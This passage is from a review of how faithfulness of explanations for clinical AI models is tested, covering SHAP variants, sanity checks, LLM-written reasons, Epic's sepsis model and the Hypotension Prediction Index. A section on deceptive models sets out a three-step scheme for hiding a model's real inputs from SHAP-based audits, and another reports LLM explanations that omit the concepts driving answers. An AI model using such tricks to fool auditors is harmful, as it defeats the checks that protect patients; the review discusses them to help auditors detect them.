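Temperature ranks higher on sufficiency because it raises the score more by itself. Blood pressure ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it also removes the large increase it produces together with high lactate.

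In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third, infidelity. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in score when software alters the inputs in many different ways. Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever runs a test must justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the list of reasons US lenders must give applicants they refuse.

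A nurse who thinks the blood-pressure cuff slipped needs a measure of comprehensiveness, to see whether the alert's score would stay high without that reading. An investigator who asks whether the listed factors were enough to produce the alert needs a measure of sufficiency. A manufacturer that published only the measure with the better result could leave one of them without an answer.

An incomplete list can do reasonably well on comprehensiveness. In the earlier hypothetical case, the screen listed lactate, heart rate and temperature, but the score had risen mainly because a colleague ordered a consultation. Suppose removing the three listed factors lowers the score from 60% to 45%, while removing the order lowers it to 25%. An auditor who tested only the listed factors would see the score fall as expected and miss the larger effect of the order. Auditors should therefore also remove unlisted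 inputs, starting with those that record what staff did.

Removing an input also requires deciding what, if anything, to put in its place. If a patient's lactate rose from 4.6 to 5, replacing the 5 with a typical patient's value may lower the score sharply. Replacing it with the earlier 4.6 may hardly change the score, even though the score depends heavily on lactate. Deleting the result may have a third effect, because the model may have learned to use the fact that staff ordered the test.

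When a removal test cuts out part of a waveform, the gap itself can lower the model's score. Heatmaps made by blanking parts of the signal have the same problem. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for ECG models, avoids removal tests for this reason, since the diagnostic meaning of an ECG lies in its shape.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

When inputs are correlated, removal tests alone cannot settle whether an explanation's list of important inputs should include one that the model never uses.

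Suppose a model uses only mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. It gives a risk of 0.4 when mean pressure is low and 0 otherwise. Half of patients have low mean pressure, so the baseline, or average risk, is 0.2. The record also contains systolic pressure, the peak in each heartbeat, which is low in exactly the same patients. When both pressures are low, the list of each input's contribution has to divide the 0.2 above the baseline between them.

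| Version of SHAP | Average risk when only systolic pressure is known | Credit to mean pressure | Credit to systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing mean pressure from all patients. Half of them have a low value, so the average risk stays at 0.2 and systolic pressure gets an attribution of 0. Conditional SHAP fills it in only from patients whose systolic pressure is also low. All of these patients have low mean pressure, so the average risk is 0.4. Systolic pressure therefore adds 0.2 if it enters the calculation first and 0 if it enters second, so its attribution is the average, 0.1. Mean pressure gets 0.1 in the same way.

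Both lists are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional list shows how the score would change if someone changed an entry in the record. The conditional list shows how much each value reveals about the score the patient is likely to get. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends interventional values for explaining why a model made a prediction, and finds conditional values more useful in some scientific work that aims to discover relationships in the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example much like this one to argue that conditional values can mislead.

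An auditor of alerts usually needs the interventional list. Suppose a second device adds 0.2 when mean pressure is low and another 0.2 when systolic pressure is low. Every patient gets the same score from both devices. Conditional SHAP gives +0.1 to each pressure for both devices, while interventional SHAP does so only for the second. The difference matters when a measurement fails, because a falsely low systolic reading would raise only the second device's score.

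Conditional values also depend on the other patients in the data. If systolic pressure were low in two thirds of patients, including everyone with low mean pressure, the same patient's list would change to +0.15 for mean pressure and +0.05 for systolic pressure, even though the model was the same.

The interventional version's own weakness is that it can test the model on patients who couldn't exist. If a patient has a systolic pressure of 80 and a mean of 55, the software may replace the mean with another patient's 90, making the average pressure higher than the peak. A model that uses both values was never trained on such a record and could return almost anything. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the substituted records for two correlated inputs, and some lie well outside the training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020)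 concludes that both versions have serious problems.

### Models built to deceive

Unrealistic test records also make deliberate deception possible. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated attacks on two popular explanation methods. Both methods run the model on altered records. LIME, for example, alters one case many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. A model that can detect altered records can treat them differently.

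A manufacturer could, for example, hide a sepsis model's reliance on consultation orders in three steps:

1. Train a small detector to tell real patient records from the mixtures that SHAP creates.
2. Score real patients with a model that relies on consultation orders.
3. Score the mixtures with a second model that relies on lactate.

Every list would then show lactate, the lists would be stable from run to run, and clinicians would find them sensible. A crude removal test could fail to expose the trick, because the altered records might also go to the second model. Realistic changes, such as adding a consultation order to the record of a patient who could well have had one, would give an auditor a better chance, and access to the code would be better still.

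An explanation can mislead in a similar way even when nobody designed the model to deceive. If the model relies on one input for real patients and another for impossible ones, the explanation will partly describe behaviour that no real patient triggers.

### Randomising the model

The randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the models had learned was left. A heatmap that explains a model should change when the model's weights are randomised.

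Heatmaps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries and needs no model at all. Two other methods, GradCAM and plain gradients, passed. (A gradient measures how much the score responds to a tiny change at each point.)

The researchers also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that the models could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted the parts of a handwritten digit that a person would expect.

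An ECG heatmap could fail in the same way. The tall spike in each heartbeat has the steepest edges in the trace, and cardiologists also examine it. A method that only coloured steep edges would highlight the spike, so its heatmap would look medically meaningful whatever the model was doing.

Looking at the images was a poor way to judge the results. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each point raised or lowered the score, were no longer related to the original signs. A display that used one colour for both positive and negative attributions would have hidden the change.

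Failing the test is strong evidence against an explanation method, but passing it proves little. Software that turned the model's weights into a random pattern of colours would also pass, because its output would change completely whenever the model changed.

### Planting a known cause

With real patient data, nobody knows for certain which inputs a complex model should have used. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the researchers decide what distinguishes one class from the other. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 datasets of artificial signals, typically 50 signals over 50 time steps. They added a constant to a known block of signals and time steps for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained several kinds of neural network to more than 95% accuracy, then checked whether explanation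 methods could find the block.

The methods often identified the right time step but not the right signal, because the heatmaps tended to highlight almost every signal at that step even when one mattered. In a hospital, such a heatmap could correctly highlight 3 a.m. but mark heart rate, temperature and oxygen as important when only the breathing rate had affected the score.

The benchmark also casts doubt on the removal test. The methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed were usually among the worst at finding the planted block. They picked out a few inputs that the model needed and many that carried no signal, and they missed much of the remaining signal.

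Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), a correction that first finds the important time steps and then ranks the signals within them. It improved the heatmaps substantially. However, a planted cause is an imperfect reference for scoring explanations, because a network may need only part of the block. An explanation that leaves out the rest may then describe the model correctly and still score lower.

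### Agreement between runs and methods

The easiest test is to run the explanation method twice on the same data. If the list of factors changes, the two lists can't both be right, and some methods do produce different lists. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, found flaws of this kind in heatmaps for time series.

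Comparing different methods takes little more effort, but the result is harder to act on. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers defined six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of top factors that two methods' lists have in common. If two lists of five share lactate, heart rate and age, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. A stricter measure also requires the direction to match. If one list shows age raising the score and the other shows age lowering it, agreement drops to 0.4.

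Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A hospital that buys a device with one built-in factor list never sees these conflicts, because the manufacturer has already chosen the explanation method.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, as the blood-pressure example shows. High agreement doesn't show that the methods are right, because a manufacturer could have trained its model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often.

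### Recent tests on patient data

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares many explanation methods on hospital records. The models used more than 130 variables from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death, readmission or a long stay. To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced a growing share of each method's top-ranked measurements with the same patient's nearest other values and averaged the change in the prediction. They measured plausibility separately, by checking whether a standard organ-failure score counts the top-ranked measurements as severe.

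These are some of the results for one of the five model designs:

| Method | Faithfulness (average change in prediction) | Plausibility (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own method | 0.076 | 0.589 |
| TSR | 0.054 | 0.573 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.051 | 0.549 |
| Dynamask | 0.032 | 0.503 |
| WinIT | 0.030 | 0.611 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.011 | 0.517 |
| Random ranking | 0.003 | 0.502 |

WinIT's explanations looked the most sensible, but removing the measurements it ranked highest changed the prediction less than half as much as removing those chosen by the researchers' method. Dynamask was about as faithful as WinIT, although its choices looked no more sensible than guesses. A manufacturer that asked doctors to pick the best-looking explanation could easily have chosen one of the less faithful methods.

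TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, did only slightly better than a random ranking. A manufacturer therefore can't cite the use of SHAP as evidence that a list for a time-series model is faithful. The result may not hold for every SHAP list, since TimeSHAP has to divide credit among thousands of combinations of hour and variable, while the ImmunoScore's list covers 22 inputs.

The researchers' own method scored best on four of the five model designs. It had an advantage because they trained part of it to pick patterns whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the test measures. On the fifth design it scored 0.016, while TSR scored 0.071, so a hospital can't assume that the best method for one model suits another.

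Tests on heart signals also distinguish whether an explanation looks plausible from whether it reflects the model. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of an ECG model for the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat linked to dangerous rhythms. It measures whether altering the highlighted region lowers the risk score, whether the highlight falls on the QT region, and whether the highlight stays in place when the signal changes slightly. The title mentions improvements only in the second and third measures. A stable heatmap can still misrepresent the model, although the paper treats stability as a sign of genuine model behaviour.

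The ECG study also shows that a faithfulness result can easily seem more certain than it is. Heartbeats from one person, like hourly predictions for one patient, aren't independent. Estimating uncertainty by person instead of by beat made the intervals for faithfulness materially wider.

### Looking inside the model

A neural network turns its inputs into internal numbers before it produces a score. Factor lists and heatmaps usually leave these numbers out. Yeo and colleagues' method analyzes them directly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the numbers from a small selection of recurring patterns. Each pattern involves a few variables over certain periods of time. For example, one pattern might combine low blood pressure with drugs that raise it, and appear in many patients with shock.

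When the researchers switched off the patterns in order of importance, the model's predictions got steadily worse, and did so faster than when the patterns were switched off in random order. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the patterns.

The names of the patterns are less well supported. A language model wrote them after seeing examples from patients in whom each pattern was strong. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 names average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but these scores measure only how plausible the names are. In a later comparison, a language model turned the patterns into written explanations, and judges mostly preferred these to explanations based on individual measurements. When the names were removed, the patterns no longer had a clear advantage.

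Combining the two approaches by using SHAP to rank internal features does not guarantee a faithful result either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings of 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation for the size of the effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, and there was no reliable correlation for its direction.

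### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write a fluent paragraph of reasons for a prediction. This is easier to read than a bar chart of SHAP values, but it is further removed from the calculation, because SHAP values come from running the model on altered inputs, while a language model generates its reasons as more text.

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) scored language models' explanations of their predictions on seven tasks, including predicting sepsis from health records. Experts first approved a list of criteria, such as the higher risk in patients over 65. Another language model then split each explanation into separate claims, discarded those that the patient's data didn't support, and scored how well the rest matched the criteria. A score of 1 means that every claim fully matched. For sepsis, six leading models scored between 0.30 and 0.56 under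 four styles of prompt. Across the tasks, the scores were not consistently linked to how accurate the predictions were.

These scores measure plausibility. A model that predicted sepsis from the time of admission alone could score 1 by writing about lactate and blood pressure, as long as the values it cited were in the record. A low score is also ambiguous, because an accurate explanation could score low if the model used unusual evidence.

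Direct tests of faithfulness use medical exam questions instead of alerts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 questions to six language models and asked each for its answer and the main clinical concepts behind it. They then deleted mentions of one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. It changed less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

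The researchers conclude that correct answers often come from shortcuts, with the reasons added afterwards. Part of the result has at least two simpler explanations. One is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A student who correctly cites fever, a stiff neck and a rash as signs of meningitis would give the same answer if one of them were missing, so deleting one clue at a time makes reasons that did contribute to the answer look as if they had no effect.

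Random variation in the answers has the opposite effect. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the least consistent model gave its usual answer only 73% of the time. Unless the deletion tests ran without that randomness, many of its answers would have changed even with nothing deleted. Wrong answers tend to be unstable, so chance could also produce much of the gap between right and wrong answers. Repeating the unchanged question, or deleting a phrase the model had not cited, would have shown how many answers change anyway. The 23.3% is therefore a rough figure, but it still doesn't support the assumption that cited reasons usually decide the answer.

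*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer by testing the model on realistic rewrites of the question. In one example, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on a Claude model's answer, but its explanations frequently omitted both. They always mentioned the physical examination, which had hardly any effect. This is a single question, but this pattern would worry an auditor most because the explanations omit concepts that a doctor would need to question.

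*LExT* (2025) rewrites a model's explanation to support the opposite answer, gives it back to the model with the original question, and checks whether the answer flips. A flip shows that the model can follow a written reason it is given, but not that its original answer came from the original reason.

### Validation or readable models instead

Some researchers think these problems are a reason to stop explaining individual predictions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case for this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). One of their objections is that, as described earlier, doctors have to guess what the model found in the highlighted area of a heatmap. Another is that an explanation is an approximation with errors of its own, so it can't reassure anyone about a particular patient. They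 recommended establishing a model's safety more directly, by validating it thoroughly in several settings, and keeping explanations mainly for developers and auditors.

The results above mostly support them. Methods that look sensible often do poorly on faithfulness, and a doctor at the bedside can't tell whether the list she is reading matches the model. Medicine also accepts treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, if trials show they work.

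But validation describes groups of patients. The Bayesian Health study found that about one flag in nine was correct, which doesn't help a clinician decide whether a particular flag is correct. Validation also can't explain to an investigator why a device that works well on average failed one patient, or show a hospital that its own patients differ from those in the study. An explanation could help with all three problems, though only if it is faithful to the model. For the investigator, a simple counterfactual could be enough.

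Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a different remedy in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). An explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, she argued, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, doctors can't fully trust it for any of them. She also disputed the belief that complex models are necessarily more accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. Developers should therefore build models that people can read from the start, such as points scores. (Rudin is also one of the researchers behind ProtoPMed-EEG, which compares recordings with past cases.)

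A recent sepsis model supports her on accuracy. Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet (2026), in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling*, summarised each patient's measurements in 98 readable variables and combined them with a simple probability formula. The AUROC was 0.983, against 0.985 for two much more complex models and 0.945 for a neural network. However, the 3,940 intensive-care patients were a selected group with fairly complete records, and about half had sepsis. The comparison might come out differently on an ordinary ward, where sepsis is rare and many values are missing. The formula is also readable only in principle, because no nurse could work through 98 variables during an alert.

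Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to raw signals. A single point on an EEG has no clinical meaning, so even ProtoPMed-EEG needs an opaque network before its readable step. Readable models also may not help people catch errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

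Developers also use the word "interpretable" for designs that Rudin's argument wouldn't cover. *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics* (Nie, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first predicts a patient's future vital signs and then uses them to predict sepsis. A doctor can judge whether the predicted decline makes sense. But the second step also uses the patient's past measurements, so the warning could rest mainly on those rather than on the predicted decline. An auditor could test this by replacing the predicted values with normal ones and checking whether the warning disappears.

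## Alerts that rest on clinicians' own actions or restate a vital sign

A factor list can match the model exactly and still mislead a doctor, because it doesn't show how the inputs got into the record. Suppose a lactate of 2.4 is at the top of the list. The list looks the same whether the hospital measures lactate in every patient on admission or a doctor ordered the test an hour ago because she suspected sepsis. The routine result is new information about the patient, but when the doctor ordered the test, the alert may partly reflect her suspicion.

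An alert can rest on clinicians' own actions, a problem researchers have raised about Epic's sepsis model. A score can also follow one vital sign so closely that it adds little to what the bedside monitor shows, and researchers have raised this problem about the Hypotension Prediction Index.

### The early Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression that scored each patient from 0 to 100, and its inputs included antibiotics. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

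In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. These figures imply that about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Performance was similarly poor at other hospitals, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 in the meta-analysis.

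Epic's higher figure came from a different way of identifying sepsis, not a miscalculation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had used billing codes, while his team used clinical criteria.

The Michigan result still included predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) set out to remove those in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Nobody can look up when a doctor first thought of sepsis, so they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had started to plan treatment. For 77,582 hospitalisations, they then took the patient's highest score before each of three cut-off times.

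| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV per flagged hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment planning as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. A test that counts every prediction made before the criteria are met therefore gives the model credit for many patients whom doctors were already treating. Without that credit, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

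Only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 can be attributed to copying doctors, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders in their records at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when they met the criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a better estimate, though still a rough one, of how much of the fall came from the Epic model's dependence on orders.

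Using each patient's highest score may have lowered both figures. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. If the researchers counted those longer stays in full, patients without sepsis had far more opportunities to reach a high score. Even so, it is hard to dismiss the finding that, before the first order, the model flagged one septic patient in five and 19 in 20 of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

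The drop also depended on which order marked the cut-off: AUROC fell to 0.53 before the blood culture order, but only to 0.61 before the fluid order. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which fits the idea that the model was detecting their suspicion. The smaller drop for fluids is less informative, because only 29% of septic patients had a fluid order, typically a few minutes after meeting the criteria, so that cut-off removed very little.

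### How much staff activity predicts on its own

Orders can be informative even without their results. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained neural networks on about 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals. The models received administrative details and the charges from the first day, but no vital signs, laboratory values or clinical notes. For example, a charge shows that staff ran a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result.

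| Outcome | AUROC from charges and administrative data | AUROC of earlier models with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is loose because the full-record figures come from other researchers' work at two hospitals. First-day charges also include treatments that only very ill patients receive. The study shows how well a model could perform by relying on staff activity, but not that any particular alert relies on it.

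The timing of a test can matter more than its result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white cell count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. A doctor who orders a blood test at 3 a.m. is usually worried about the patient. A factor list that showed "white cells: normal" as raising the risk would look faulty, but it might describe the model correctly.

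When a model relies on orders, its score can also stay high after the doctor has stopped suspecting a condition. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a test for a condition with a poor outlook. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the order keeps the score high. If she then orders more tests to find out why, those orders could raise the score again.

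Care-process inputs (records of what staff did) can still be legitimate. CONCERN, Columbia's deterioration score, deliberately uses nurses' behaviour, and a doctor covering several wards at night could well find a summary of where her colleagues are worried useful. The harm comes when a doctor takes an alert based on her own order as a second opinion.

### The updated Epic model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model that uses many decision trees and that hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They also moved the cut-off earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that order came before the patient met sepsis criteria.

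| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order, correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The fall was at most 0.03, which is strong evidence that most of the new model's accuracy doesn't come from repeating these orders. The model could still depend on other things staff do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration, procedures and nurses' assessments among the model's inputs, and staff who are uneasy about a patient may change any of these before they order a culture.

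The alerts were also live during the study. If an alert at 2 p.m. led a doctor to order a culture at 2.20, the study would count the alert as 20 minutes ahead of the staff, although it had caused the order. The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert could also help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. This effect was probably modest, because Wong and colleagues found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, and the hospitals already had alerts from the old one. The researchers could not test both models silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts.

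Whether the model's score is usable also depends on what staff do. Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. The researchers at Michigan excluded 30% of the encounters with sepsis because of this rule. A hospital that is slow to draw blood may therefore get no usable score for some of its sickest arriving patients.

The new model still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic encounters, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters were correctly flagged. Of the individual scores above that threshold, only 2% to 4% came in the four hours before sepsis.

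### Testing a model before staff suspect anything

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, propose a general procedure for checking models of this kind. They distinguish the problem from data leakage, which means that a model received information in testing that it could not have had at the time of the prediction. A discharge diagnosis used to predict sepsis on the day of admission is leakage. A lactate order placed at 2 p.m. and used at 2.15 p.m. is not, because it was already in the record. A model can pass every check for leakage and still be useless until a doctor orders the test. (The terms are not settled. Kamran and colleagues call their own finding "label leakage".)

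The procedure has four main steps:

1. State which patients the model is for, at what stage of care staff will use it, what it predicts and how far ahead.
2. Trace each important input to its origin, which may be routine monitoring, a standing protocol or somebody's suspicion.
3. Choose an observable marker of when staff first suspected the problem.
4. Measure performance before that marker, then repeat the test with other plausible markers.

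Tracing the origins of the inputs is still necessary after deleting all the orders, because clinicians' suspicions also affect how often ordinary measurements appear. A nurse who suspects sepsis may take the temperature every half hour. Suspicion can also affect the recorded outcome, for example if researchers date the start of an illness from the first antibiotic.

Every marker of when a clinician first suspected a problem has a weakness. A note that says "suspected bile leak" is the most direct record, but the doctor may write it hours later or not at all. A culture order has a clear time, but it may come from a screening protocol that applies to everyone. Antibiotics usually come later still, and diagnosis codes can lag by days. Using a later marker makes the model look better, because its alerts appear earlier relative to the clinician's suspicion.

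The official onset of sepsis is often too late to use for judging whether an alert is early. Sepsis-3, the definition that many developers use for training, dates the onset from signs of infection and organ dysfunction. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert four hours before that onset would come three hours after the average time they recommended.

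Some manufacturers may want to make the stronger claim that a device recognises a change in the patient before the staff do. For this claim, Yang and colleagues require a separate judgement of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing the model's output or what happened later. For example, they might find no clear change at 4 a.m. but find one at 6 a.m., four hours before the first order at 10 a.m.

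| Time of the first alert | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | A prediction, made before the reviewers could see a change |
| 5 a.m. | Unclear, because the change became recognisable at some point between 4 and 6 |
| 7 a.m. | Recognition of a change three hours before the first order |
| 11 a.m. | No lead over staff, who had already acted |

During such a test, the model has to run without showing clinicians its alerts, so that the alerts don't cause the orders. Reviewers must also see records of patients who stayed well, or they would learn to expect deterioration in everyone.

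Yang and colleagues propose the framework but analysed no patient data to support it. The full version would need many hours of expert review, which a small hospital may not be able to afford. The four basic steps are much cheaper because order times are already in the record. They would be useful for the Bayesian Health device, whose inputs include consult orders and whose validation study accepted flags up to 24 hours after the onset of sepsis.

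### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The US company Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. The index runs from 0 to 100, and software calculates it from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. As *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* explains, the index predicts a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg that lasts at least a minute.

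The design of the Hypotension Prediction Index suggests that it should detect more than blood pressure itself. The developers screened over 3,000 features of the circulation and kept 23, according to *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial in the journal *Anesthesiology*. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that in the original study, sensitivity was 88% and specificity 87% fifteen minutes before an episode, and both were 92% five minutes before.

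Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argue that the developers' selection of data exaggerated how well the current pressure predicts hypotension. The developers counted a pressure below 65 as hypotension, but counted a patient as free of it only when the pressure was above 75, which left out patients whose pressure settled between the two.

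An invented example uses 1,000 moments during surgery and a rule that sends an alert whenever the mean pressure is 75 or lower.

| | All moments | After leaving out stable moments between 65 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure 65 to 75, hypotension follows | 100 | 100 |
| Pressure 65 to 75, no hypotension follows | 200 | 0 |
| Pressure above 75, hypotension follows | 35 | 35 |
| Pressure above 75, no hypotension follows | 665 | 665 |
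| Sensitivity of the rule | 74% | 74% |
| Specificity of the rule | 77% | 100% |
| PPV per alert | 33% | 100% |

The rule and the patients' physiology are the same in both columns. The rule has perfect specificity and PPV in one only because the analyst removed all its false alerts. In an operating theatre, a patient with a pressure of 70 may well stay at 70, and the anaesthetist will still get the alert.

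Since the index uses the current pressure, Enevoldsen and Vistisen expect its own results to be too high as well. The selection may also have damaged the model itself. If pressure almost separates the two groups in the training data, a model can improve little by using the other features. In their 2024 position paper, *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, they argue that the index may have learned almost exclusively from mean pressure.

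In their editorial on the 2022 paper, Wijeysundera and colleagues (2022) also doubted the original results. Because hypotension during surgery can follow sudden blood loss or a surgeon's movement, they considered such accurate prediction "not impossible, but arguably unlikely". They called for validation studies without the selection bias.

### Comparing the index with a pressure alarm

If the critics are right, an ordinary alarm on mean pressure should do about as well as the index. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the simultaneous mean pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99, with the index rising as pressure fell.

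If the index ranks moments by danger in nearly the same order as mean pressure does, its AUROC can hardly be much higher than that of mean pressure. But a correlation across the whole range of pressures may hide differences within a small part of it. The index could still help to distinguish between two patients who both have a pressure of 72, which is in the range where an anaesthetist most needs help.

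The comparison also depends on where the alarm is set. A mean pressure alarm at 65 mmHg gives no warning, because a pressure below 65 is the event the index is meant to predict. A fair test would raise the alarm's threshold until both methods produced about the same number of alerts, then compare their warning times and errors. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, used suitable measures for this: the time from alert to event, the PPV and the share of episodes each method missed. When they published, they described it as unclear whether mean pressure could replace the index.

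Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), several of them employees of the manufacturer, Edwards, have accepted part of the criticism. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, they acknowledge that the original validation left out a "grey zone". In response, they re-analysed nine earlier studies, first using the original method of working back from known episodes of hypotension to the index, and then starting from the index and looking at what happened next, as an anaesthetist would.

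A forward analysis that keeps the grey zone can answer the objection about selection, but not, by itself, the one about mean pressure, because a score that only restated the pressure would also predict hypotension fairly well. To answer that second objection, researchers have to compare the score with a pressure alarm on the same recordings.

Supporters can also point to trials in which patients had less hypotension when anaesthetists used the index. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled nine studies with 364 patients in each group. It measured the depth of hypotension multiplied by its duration, so ten minutes at 60 mm Hg, which is 5 mm Hg below the threshold, would count as 50. This measure was 0.57 standard deviations lower with the index, a moderate effect. However, the editorial counted three small trials in which the index reduced hypotension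 and a fourth, with 214 patients, in which it did not.

The control groups in the pooled studies received each hospital's standard care, so the benefit may have come from acting earlier or watching more closely. Onderzoek met mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, describes a trial to test this explanation. Its researchers suggest that treating patients at a mean pressure of, for example, 72 might work equally well. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, is a protocol for a blinded randomised trial of the same question. Its non-inferiority design tests whether the alarm is worse than the index by more than a margin fixed in advance. If it isn't, hospitals could get the benefit from monitors they already own.

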